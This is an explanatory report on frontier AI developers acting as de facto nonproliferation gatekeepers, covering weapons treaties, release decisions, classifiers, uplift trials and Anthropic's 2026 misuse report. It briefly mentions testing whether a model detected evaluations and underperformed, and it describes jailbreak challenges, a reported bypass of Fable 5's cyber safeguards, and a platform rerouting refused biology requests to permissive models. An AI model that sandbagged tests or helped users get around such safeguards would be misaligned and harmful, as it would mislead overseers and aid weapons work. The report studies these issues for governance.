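# Private companies as de facto nonproliferation actors and the accountability gap

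## What do weapons treaties require of private companies?

Nonproliferation is the effort to stop weapons, and the materials and knowledge needed to make them, from spreading to more states or groups. It relies mainly on treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which bind governments. Specialists group these weapons with radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material, under the abbreviation CBRN. Companies have long mattered to nonproliferation because they make many of the chemicals, reactor parts and laboratory instruments that a weapons programme would need, but they have mostly acted under laws that governments wrote for the purpose. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do comparable work, with much less law to guide them, when they decide who may use models that could help someone build a weapon and how much help those models give.

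One such decision dates from 9 June 2026, when the US developer Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically passed certain biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch. It did this with a classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks or flags dangerous ones. As the company had expected, people with everyday questions about symptoms or lab results also got the weaker model.

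Anthropic's own assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning the ability to do more than they could without the tool. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months, so Anthropic launched with a crude one and refined it afterwards. On 7 August it narrowed the block, which cut diversions by about 85% in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic promised professional researchers in those fields trusted access, which limits a capability to users whose identity and purpose have been checked.

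The launch was a release decision, which is a developer's choice to publish a model's weights, offer the model to everyone, limit it to vetted users, or withhold it. A model has open weights when anyone can download its trained parameters, and the developer cannot then withdraw the model or control its use. No weapons treaty required Anthropic to launch with a block on biology queries.

National governments can still intervene. Fable 5 went offline later in June, and the Trump administration made its return conditional on fixing a weakness in its safeguards, as the online commentary *AI #173* recorded at the time. The dispute concerned computer code rather than biology, and no treaty body intervened.

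### What the treaties forbid, and whom they bind

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides its parties into two groups. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. The other parties promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. They also accept safeguards, through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

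All these duties fall on states. The NPT has no article on companies and none that requires a party to pass a law. It covers private reactor operators only because its safeguards apply to all peaceful nuclear activity on a state's territory or under its control. The ban on assistance concerns only help to states. In 1968, the drafters were not mainly worried about a group building its own bomb.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* summarises the first article as an undertaking never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. A later article forbids states to transfer such weapons or help others acquire them. The treaty applies to companies indirectly, through Article IV, which requires each state to take the measures necessary to prohibit and prevent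 the banned activities within its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Its wording refers only to the weapons themselves, not to the ban on transfer and assistance, but later conferences of the parties have asked states to legislate against those acts as well.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 goes furthest in requiring states to control private companies. Article I, in PacLII's text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), prohibits states from developing, producing, holding, transferring or using chemical weapons, and from assisting "anyone" in doing so "in any way". Article VII is more specific than the BWC about national law. States must pass laws that prohibit individuals and companies from doing what the Convention prohibits, and must set up a National Authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's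 international body. The OPCW says the treaty emphasises national law because its inspections extend to private chemical plants. Article VI adds a duty to regulate. VERTIC, a London organisation that helps states draft such laws, interprets this duty in its guide *National Implementation Measures* as requiring oversight of activities that involve toxic chemicals and their precursors.

### How a treaty duty reaches a company

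Weapons treaties bind states, and their requirements reach companies through national law. A state makes commitments to other states, and its legislature turns them into a statute with offences and penalties. Officials then enforce the statute by licensing activities, inspecting premises or prosecuting offenders. A company that breaks these rules is therefore liable under national law rather than under the treaty.

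India's statute on the Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty's obligations reach private companies. According to the reasons for the law, reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, India needs a National Authority to meet its obligations as a party, and that authority needs continuous, timely data from industrial units across the country. Declared facilities must be ready for routine inspections, and any location may face a challenge inspection at short notice. An Indian chemical manufacturer can look up what it must do and which office it answers to.

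Not every state has built this chain. In OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), the count at 31 July 2025 was as follows:

| CWC parties | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All parties | 193 | 100% |
| Reported some implementing law | 166 | 86% |
| Law covers all the basic measures | 130 | 67% |
| Law covers only some of them | 36 | 19% |
| Reported no law | 27 | 14% |

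The basic measures are modest: definitions, controls on listed and toxic chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, jurisdiction over offences abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a National Authority. Twenty-eight years after the CWC entered into force, a third of its parties had not reported adopting all of them. These figures are self-reported, and only nine of the 27 states with no reported law answered the OPCW's 2025 request for an update. The OPCW responds with reminders, legal advice and training. States have implemented this explicit duty unevenly, even though everyone agrees the substances are dangerous, so they seem unlikely to extend the vaguer duties to a new technology unprompted.

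The UN Security Council tried to close part of this gap after the terrorist attacks of the early 2000s. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a briefing page from a disarmament group, describes the aim as addressing weapons acquisition by non-state actors, which existing rules had largely left aside. The Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every member state, including those outside the treaties. Paragraph 2 requires states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from attempting, assisting or financing such acts. The resolution's definition of a non-state actor covers any individual or entity, including a company, that acts without a state's lawful authority.

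To prevent proliferation, paragraph 3 requires states to keep "appropriate" controls over "related materials" through accounting, physical protection, border checks, and export rules that cover end users. A footnote defines related materials as materials, equipment and technology that are covered by the relevant treaties and arrangements or appear on national control lists. On a plain reading, paragraph 3 does not cover an AI model that no treaty, arrangement or list mentions. A government could change that for its own territory by listing such models. Paragraph 6 encourages states to develop control lists, but the resolution does not specify what to put on them.

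If a state writes no rule for a new technology, a person who uses it to make a weapon still commits a crime wherever the basic prohibitions are in force, because those cover the weapon regardless of how it was made. A supplier that knowingly helps may be guilty as an accomplice. The state itself may have fallen short of its treaty obligations, since the BWC and the CWC both require "necessary" measures, though each state largely decides for itself what is necessary. But a supplier that sells the technology in good faith and without precautions has broken no weapons law. Any precautions it takes are company policy, which weapons law allows it to relax at any time.

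International bodies cannot close the accountability gap on their own. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW has no power to make an AI company submit its tests for outside review, disclose the results of attacks on its own models, or consult anyone before deploying a new version. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2025, but the panel assesses evidence and does not supervise anyone. It describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political (Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, 2026).

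### Why AI models fit the treaties badly

The prohibitions cover AI-assisted weapons development fairly well. Article II of the CWC defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. Toxic chemicals and their precursors count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted use and held in types and quantities consistent with that use. The same definition applies to a new poison designed with the help of an AI model.

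The difficulty lies in the licences, declarations and inspections that should stop a weapon before it is built. These controls cover only things that an official can list. Article III of the NPT applies to certain nuclear materials and to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for working with them. The CWC's verification measures depend on schedules of named chemicals. Resolution 1540 does mention technology, but only technology that somebody has already specified.

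A general-purpose model is hard to put on a control list. The same system can explain a scientific paper, find the fault in an experiment, write software or plan a project for anyone with access. The list would have to cover either the whole model, which is used almost entirely for harmless work, or particular answers, which do not exist until somebody asks for them. Inspectors also can't rely on quantity as they can with chemicals. Tonnes of a precursor at a firm with no use for it are evidence of purpose, but a single question from a vaccine researcher may look the same as one from someone who wants to make a weapon.

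In *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the OPCW's scientific advisers treat AI as an evolving ecosystem rather than a single technology. They warn that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals, and that future threats may involve chemicals outside the existing schedules. They add that automated laboratories could alter the traditional signs of weapons work by reducing the need for human skill. Their recommendations for more monitoring, outreach and training are addressed to the OPCW itself. They place no duty on developers, and an advisory group could hardly impose one.

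Comparing AI to nuclear technology has similar problems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the standard objections: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, and non-state actors do much of the research and development. Hatz does not conclude that the comparison is useless. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful, and several of the proposals she reviews treat advanced chips as a physical chokepoint, as fissile material is for nuclear weapons. Controls on chips might limit who can train a frontier model, but they would do little to limit what users can learn from a finished model, the subject of decisions like the one on Fable 5.

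### De facto roles and accountability

Sofi compares the weapons specialists Anthropic and OpenAI have been hiring with the verification officers of international bodies. Their skills may well be alike, but a public authority delegates a treaty inspector's role, sets its limits and can review how the inspector performs it. The AI companies have a de facto role, which no authority gave them and which they hold because they control something other people want. The comparison is also a little generous to the companies, since their specialists examine their own employer's product, while an inspector examines somebody else's plant.

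Scholars of regulation call a private party a gatekeeper if it can prevent others' wrongdoing by withholding a good or service they need. Some gatekeepers act because a statute requires them to. In September 2026, US Representative Greg Casar complained that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction" (Common Dreams, *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model*, 2026).

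A company with a de facto role can also rewrite its own mandate. Developers' safety policies often contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. According to Sofi, Anthropic's policy once committed the company to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before crossing such a threshold. The February 2026 version replaced that commitment with public goals that the company itself calls non-binding, a change that required nobody else's consent. Anthropic's public reasoning, which may be sound, was that a pause by one developer achieves little if its competitors carry on.

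This is a problem of accountability, which the political scientist Mark Bovens defined in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An Indian chemical manufacturer is accountable to its government in this sense because it must file declarations, inspectors can question them, and a court can punish violations.

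The same test gives a different result for Anthropic's conduct in November 2026. CyberScoop reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models because the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The explanation was public and the delay was costly. But Anthropic had set the standard, judged itself against it and chosen the consequence, so it was both actor and forum. An accountability gap exists when a company's decisions affect the public and no outside body can demand an explanation, judge it and impose consequences, even if every decision is a good one.

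Legitimacy is separate from accountability. It is the right to make decisions that others have reason to accept, as distinct from the power to make them. A company might answer to a strict regulator for its classifiers and still have no good claim to decide which of the world's biologists may use its best model.

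## How does an AI company's release decision affect the spread of weapons?

A release decision determines who can use a dangerous capability, how closely the developer can monitor them, and whether the developer can later reverse the decision. Large developers follow similar steps in making it. They describe how someone might use a model to cause mass harm, test whether the model would help, and compare the results with a capability threshold in their own policy. If the model reaches or may reach the threshold, they add safeguards before choosing how to release it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN risks in roughly this order, and also considers whether the model detected the tests and underperformed in them.

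### The steps in one case: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published a detailed account of the process in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under what it calls AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had applied to earlier models. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the threat as a person without expert training who relies on a model for guidance over weeks or months and asks it dozens of questions. Anthropic consulted outside advisers on this threat, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and kept the details internal. The rest of the process depends on this description of the threat. The company conceded that its protection was weaker against someone who needs only a little help or who pursues a kind of weapon it had not focused on.

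A model crosses Anthropic's capability threshold for CBRN weapons if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic science or engineering background in obtaining, producing or deploying them. Anthropic never established that Opus 4 could do this, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* says the company had not yet determined whether the model needed the stronger protections. But Anthropic's policy required them unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and Opus 4's improved test results meant it could no longer show that.

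The main safeguard was a set of classifiers trained to block the relevant weapons work in real time. Slower, more powerful classifiers searched the traffic afterwards for signs of evasion. Anthropic also paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a whole subject.

Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifiers in a public challenge where participants tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the safeguards on the first question, four managed all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. This is good evidence that classifiers slow people down, although the ones Anthropic deployed were smaller and possibly weaker. The company expected an effective, publicly known jailbreak to exist on 10 to 20% of days, or fewer. It accepted this partly because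 the kind of attacker it had in mind would need help for weeks, and it thought it could often fix a jailbreak within days.

With these safeguards in place, Anthropic gave the public general access to Opus 4 and exempted some vetted customers from the classifiers.

OpenAI made a comparable decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for its user. It treated the product as having "High" biological and chemical capability under its own policy, although OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* acknowledges that the company lacked definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help someone cause biological harm. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (AI Lab Watch, 2025) reports that by late August, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said their most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities. Until that spring, companies had argued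 that their models were safe because they could not help much. Now the argument depends on the safeguards working, and AI Lab Watch found the published evidence for them very uneven. It rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's evidence as decent, but said Google had disclosed almost nothing and xAI had not explained what its "filters" were.

### What each form of release gives away

The last step determines how far the capability spreads.

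| Form of release | Who gains the capability | What the company can monitor | Whether it can reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone able to download and run the model, including people who disable its safeguards | Nothing on other people's machines | No |
| General access | Anyone with an account, within the limits that the classifiers impose | Requests and answers on its own service | Yes, for future use |
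| Trusted access | People and organisations that pass a check | Requests and answers, linked to a known user and purpose | Yes, one user at a time |
| Withheld | The company's staff and any outside testers it admits | Use on its own systems | Yes, by releasing the model later |

A company can offer the same model with different safeguards to different users. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, as Axios reported at their launch in June 2026. Anthropic offers Fable 5, with the full set of classifiers, to everyone, and Mythos 5, with some of them lifted, to selected partners. It keeps all traffic to both models for 30 days to look for misuse spread across many requests.

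Events that month also showed how quickly a company can withdraw general access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June, three days after launch, to keep both models from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. No order could have cut off every user of a model with open weights. General access is still only partly reversible, because users keep what they have already learned.

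Trusted access depends on good vetting. An approved customer might have bad intentions or have their credentials stolen. In 2025 Anthropic considered both unlikely because it checks applicants by hand, sets security requirements for them and continues to monitor their use.

Whichever form of release a company chooses, a thief who copies the model's weights gets everything that open weights would have provided. In 2025, AI Lab Watch called xAI's claim to be secure against non-state thieves "very implausible", and judged Google's stated level of security believable but too low for its models at the time.

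### Three restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, not because of CBRN weapons. The model could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, financial networks and hospitals. Anthropic first gave it to selected companies and government agencies, which could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* credits the decision with buying time for defenders, but calls it an ad hoc success that happened only because one company chose to act responsibly.

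A similar head start would probably achieve less in biology. Software firms can often repair a known flaw in days or weeks, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. SecureBio also notes that biological threats reproduce themselves and favour the attacker.

Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone and relied on classifiers to hold back its most dangerous abilities. The near-total block on biology at launch reflected a wider view of the threat than in 2025, when the Opus 4 safeguards focused on people with little training. By August 2026, Anthropic was also citing the US intelligence community's view that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which a frontier model could accelerate. It added that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

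A classifier that reads only the request cannot reliably distinguish people with harmful intentions from honest scientists. When Anthropic relaxed its other limits, it therefore kept blocking all dual-use research and, as a safety margin, some questions that were very likely harmless. Much of the burden falls on professional biologists, and Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for drug development.

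Google's decision to delay the wider release of Gemini 4 Argon was again about hacking. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, announced the model as "rolling out soon" and wrote that safe release at this level "requires a phased approach". *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts would get it at first, to avoid misuse by hackers. Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access. It said it had designed Argon to refuse requests that could help develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but did not give such weapons as the reason for the delay.

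On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced that Argon was available to everyone, so the restriction had lasted 13 days. Anthropic made a model of the same class as Mythos Preview generally available about two months after the preview. Both companies delayed wide access only briefly, while they worked on safeguards or gathered feedback from testers.

Google has also used trusted access in biology. *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was expanding access to its models for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners in an effort to improve disease surveillance and speed up vaccine design. A company that controls access can therefore strengthen defences as well as withhold help from attackers, provided it chooses the right partners.

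### How much do models help with biological weapons?

The case for restricting what AI models can do in biology depends on whether a model would materially help someone who wants to make a weapon. The easiest evidence to gather comes from written tests. AI Lab Watch noted that by mid-2025 frontier models outperformed almost all expert virologists on questions in the virologists' own specialties. SecureBio combines several tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, and scores on it have clearly risen across generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family, but only because their developers have trained or equipped them to refuse risky questions.

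Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. An AI model can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, but, as SecureBio points out, a person who wants to cause biological harm must still obtain materials and equipment and make the procedures work. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg ask whether the tests behind decisions like the one on Opus 4 measure an amateur's real chances of causing such harm.

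Uplift trials come closer to answering this question because they compare people who have a model with people who do not. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. After this and other tests, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model provided the level of uplift described in its threshold.

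A larger laboratory trial found much less benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet only. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that chance easily explains.

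The details are a little less reassuring, because participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI reduced the chance of success) to 2.62 (AI more than doubled it). The headline percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on finishing the whole sequence.

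The two trials are compatible, because a model can improve a written plan without giving anyone the skill to carry it out. For novices using mid-2025 models, the laboratory result is the better guide, and it suggests the danger was smaller than written test scores implied. It is weaker evidence about trained scientists, whom a state programme could employ, and about later models. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Both that finding and the company's warning of significant uplift come from its own assessments, and predicting what either would mean in a weapons laboratory still involves a lot of guesswork.

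### Why uncertain evidence leaves the company a wide choice

When it released Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that AI help with CBRN weapons was "not yet empirically established" and that nobody could quantify the risk from solid real-world data. Its policy required safeguards that were robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The policy set no numerical target, so that phrase could reasonably be read in several ways. Anthropic acknowledged that a stricter reading would require protection against even unlikely routes to a weapon, or safeguards that never fail. It decided that the policy required significant obstacles to the most likely routes, and concluded that its safeguards met that standard.

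Anthropic also chose the baseline for measuring harm, counting whatever its model added to the tools that attackers had in 2023. This choice favoured caution, because a new model looks more dangerous compared with those tools than with its current rivals. Another developer could compare the same model with current rivals, find little added harm and release it with weaker safeguards. Neither baseline would be plainly unreasonable.

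Companies can revise their own safety policies. In May 2024, Google introduced its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out capability levels and the precautions for each. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists new versions in February and September 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, published in April 2026. Frequent revision makes sense while knowledge of the risk is changing, but the same freedom to revise allowed Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause.

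Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in 2025 because the evidence about their models' risks was uncertain, but developers have also released models without strong safeguards under similar uncertainty. AI Lab Watch argues that, for the generation just before Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, companies claimed their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities although their tests did not show this. The difference was the burden of proof. Under a rule like Anthropic's, a developer that cannot interpret its results must add safeguards, while a developer that waits for proof of danger could treat the same results as permission to release the model.

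Biology makes the problem worse because there may be no obvious point at which a model becomes dangerous. SecureBio expects the risk to emerge along a spectrum, from slight assistance to help with designing or obtaining a pathogen. At present, SecureBio says, individual companies decide largely on their own where on that spectrum to restrict access. No outside standard sets how many harmless questions a developer should block to stop a dangerous one. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block, it consulted experts inside and outside the company but wrote the classifier's new rules itself.

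### How rivals and open weights limit one company's restraint

Withholding a capability only keeps it from people who cannot get it elsewhere. The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates this limit. The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way past the model's cyber safeguards. The bypass had led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic then tested other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

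One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which has published the weights of other models in the Kimi K2 series. Restrictions on a US company's service do not affect copies of such models that people have already downloaded. On this evidence, the suspension of Fable 5 kept legitimate users from the whole model for more than two weeks but denied attackers little of what the reported technique would have given them. However, the comparison covers one narrow set of hacking tasks and does not show that Kimi K2.7 matches Fable 5 in biology, where Anthropic says its model offers something new.

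A company can also justify an irreversible release partly by comparing its model with rival models. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, since outsiders might try the same once they had the weights. That version performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold, and was at most marginally more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

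This is a reasonable judgement about one model. But once gpt-oss was published, the next developer could use it as a baseline for judging its own model. Each developer in a series could truthfully report that its model added only a little to what anyone can download, but these additions would accumulate, and the developers could not withdraw them.

Some AI companies' safety policies let their safeguards depend on what competitors do. AI Lab Watch documented that in 2025, the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic each let the company lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without equivalent protection. Google said that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI set the strictest conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and remain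 more protective than the rival. Even with such conditions, the least careful developer capable of building a dangerous model can influence how careful the others remain.

A rival can also copy a restricted model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). Axios reported that Fable 5 routes some distillation requests to a weaker model, as it does with risky biology questions. If a copy had open weights, the original developer could no longer limit who used the copied abilities.

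Restricting a model is still useful while it is clearly ahead of what people can download. It delays the spread of the most dangerous abilities, which gives governments and laboratories time to improve their defences. AI Lab Watch considers misuse through a company's own service a fairly small problem, because the developer only has to keep its model from adding to what attackers can already get from open-weight models, stolen models and services with weak safeguards. As those alternatives improve, the same safeguards prevent less harm but still block questions from honest researchers.

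## What happens when an AI company finds possible weapons work by its users?

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can examine what people ask it. Sometimes the questions come from a laboratory or weapons workshop that governments know little about, and the developer must decide what to do with that knowledge. The fullest public example is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, which covers misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report describes five biological research projects and six cases of conventional-weapons work, along with hacking, fraud and surveillance. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had before published evidence that people might be using its product to develop biological weapons.

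### The eleven cases

The purpose of the conventional-weapons work was usually clear. Three of the six cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to work on guided rockets and missiles. Within hours of test-firing one rocket, its members asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. In Russia, users who Anthropic believed were a small freelance team wrote software for a swarm of armed drones. One user in China drafted a proposal for an anti-torpedo system, and another built software for planning attacks on air defences and later set its default scenario to targets in Taiwan.

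The other two users did not design weapons. One, in China, gathered intelligence on directed-energy weapons and their suppliers. The other, at a Moscow design bureau, sought dual-use goods for Russian customers and told his or her director that this was a way around European trade controls.

Anthropic notes that governments, UN panels and outside investigators uncovered such programmes in the past, often by piecing together recovered hardware. In this case Anthropic, a software supplier, saw the work while the engineers were still correcting their mistakes. It banned the accounts, but the group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

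The biological cases are harder to interpret:

| Research | What concerned Anthropic | What its classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for work that could make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful | The work was to take place at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | The results could help someone create a pandemic strain, and the researcher hid his or her identity | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest ones |
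| Grant application on how the smallpox family of viruses resists the immune system | A state-linked laboratory was using covert access | Let the work through, because its stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| Catalogue and design tool for venom toxins, aimed at new medicines | The state supported the work, and some of the toxins could disable people | Largely let the work through |
| Computer redesign of several toxins, presented mainly as medical research | The researcher asked Claude to keep the substances vague in reports to a national programme | Largely let the work through |

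The headline of Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, fits the first case best. In the last three cases, Claude gave substantial help before Anthropic banned the accounts. In the third case, it drafted a complete application in about an hour. Anthropic says its classifier let the toxin work through by design, because the company built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic estimates that the older models provided limited uplift, mostly clerical help with planning and data.

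Anthropic also reviewed a month of Claude use that it tied to "adversarial state institutions" and counted about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had significant dual-use potential. The physician and journalist Céline Gounder points out that the company did not identify the projects or say how many fell into the second group (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). The category is Anthropic's own, and no weapons treaty defines it.

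### One case from detection to the operator's return

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The scientists applying for the grant proposed gain-of-function research, which genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The classifier made this first decision automatically, using rules that Anthropic had written.

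Anthropic then reviewed the blocked request. It could have stopped there, since the evidence suggested that the classifier had blocked every related exchange. It continued because of the subject of the research and signs that civilian scientists would carry it out at a military institute. Anthropic calls this combination "concerning enough" for a full threat investigation, but gives no rule for deciding when a case meets that standard.

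Anthropic's investigators connected the request to a platform that supplied AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Many of them were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developers knew that Claude's refusals bothered these customers, so they used a competitor's model for sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not name the competitor or say whether its model answered.

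By the end of the investigation in May, Anthropic had banned every account it associated with the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that gave the platform access. It had also shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with unnamed "government authorities". Anthropic's own terms of service allowed it to ban the accounts without anyone's permission, and no outside body reviewed the decision.

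The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform again under new identities, and the scientists could still reach Claude. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, using code that Claude had largely written. The research continued, and Claude helped edit its results. Anthropic infers that the project had by then gone beyond a funding proposal, and says it is still banning related accounts as it finds them.

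Losing an account is a modest penalty for a research group with state support. Anthropic can end a contract, but it cannot enter a laboratory, question a scientist or secure a sample. It also could not make the competitor refuse. If the competitor's model answered, the classifier had only moved the request to a company with a lower standard. The investigation may have been more useful for the information it gave at least one government about a research programme and a supply network that the government might not have known about.

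### What counted as suspicious

Anthropic does not claim to know the purpose of any of the five biological projects. Speaking to Volz about the chikungunya case, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." He added that gain-of-function research at a military institution was still concerning.

Anthropic's reasoning starts from the dual-use nature of biology. Since capable states can disguise their requests, a user who openly asks for a weapon is probably unsophisticated. Scientists may also not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation whose biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. Investigators should therefore look beyond a single request to its context, such as who is paying,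 where the work will happen and what the user is hiding.

This is sensible advice for an investigator, but it makes innocence very hard to establish. If people running a weapons programme would give the same peaceful explanation, that explanation cannot clear anyone, and neither can the scientist's sincerity. The investigator then has to rely entirely on contextual signs, which are weaker evidence than they appear.

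Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, challenged several of them in comments to Gounder. He said that all the pathogens in the report circulate naturally somewhere in the world and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute is not necessarily running an offensive programme either, since the US military sponsors research on infectious diseases that could affect its troops. He concluded that it was "not possible to determine what, if any, relationship this research had" to a state weapons programme.

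Secrecy is the most ambiguous sign. Koblentz accepts that hidden access can indicate a weapons programme, but it can also mean that scientists want the best available tools to advance their careers. An anonymous specialist in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help that their American and European colleagues get. Anthropic's regional block also causes some of this secrecy. The company refuses service to everyone in certain countries, so any scientist there who uses Claude has to conceal something, whatever the research is for.

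The request to keep the toxin reports vague is better evidence, because a regional block does not explain why a scientist would hide the subject of the work from readers of a progress report. It is still far from proof, since researchers also keep secrets for commercial or bureaucratic reasons.

Koblentz would judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme by examining the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and any other evidence that the country has such a programme. Anthropic had some of this evidence in its users' messages. An intelligence agency could combine such evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and years of files on the institution.

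According to Volz, Anthropic erred on the side of caution because missing real weapons work could have severe consequences. Whether that reason is sufficient depends on how the company acts on its suspicion. Wrongly refusing a request wastes some of a scientist's time, and wrongly banning an account does more harm. A mistaken report to a government could put the scientist under surveillance or cause an international dispute, so reporting ought to require better evidence. Anthropic has not published separate standards for these steps.

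In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it did not need to determine the users' intent. A breach of the regional rule is much easier to prove than a weapons purpose. But the bans do not show whether the research was dangerous, even though the cases appear in a chapter on "biological misuse".

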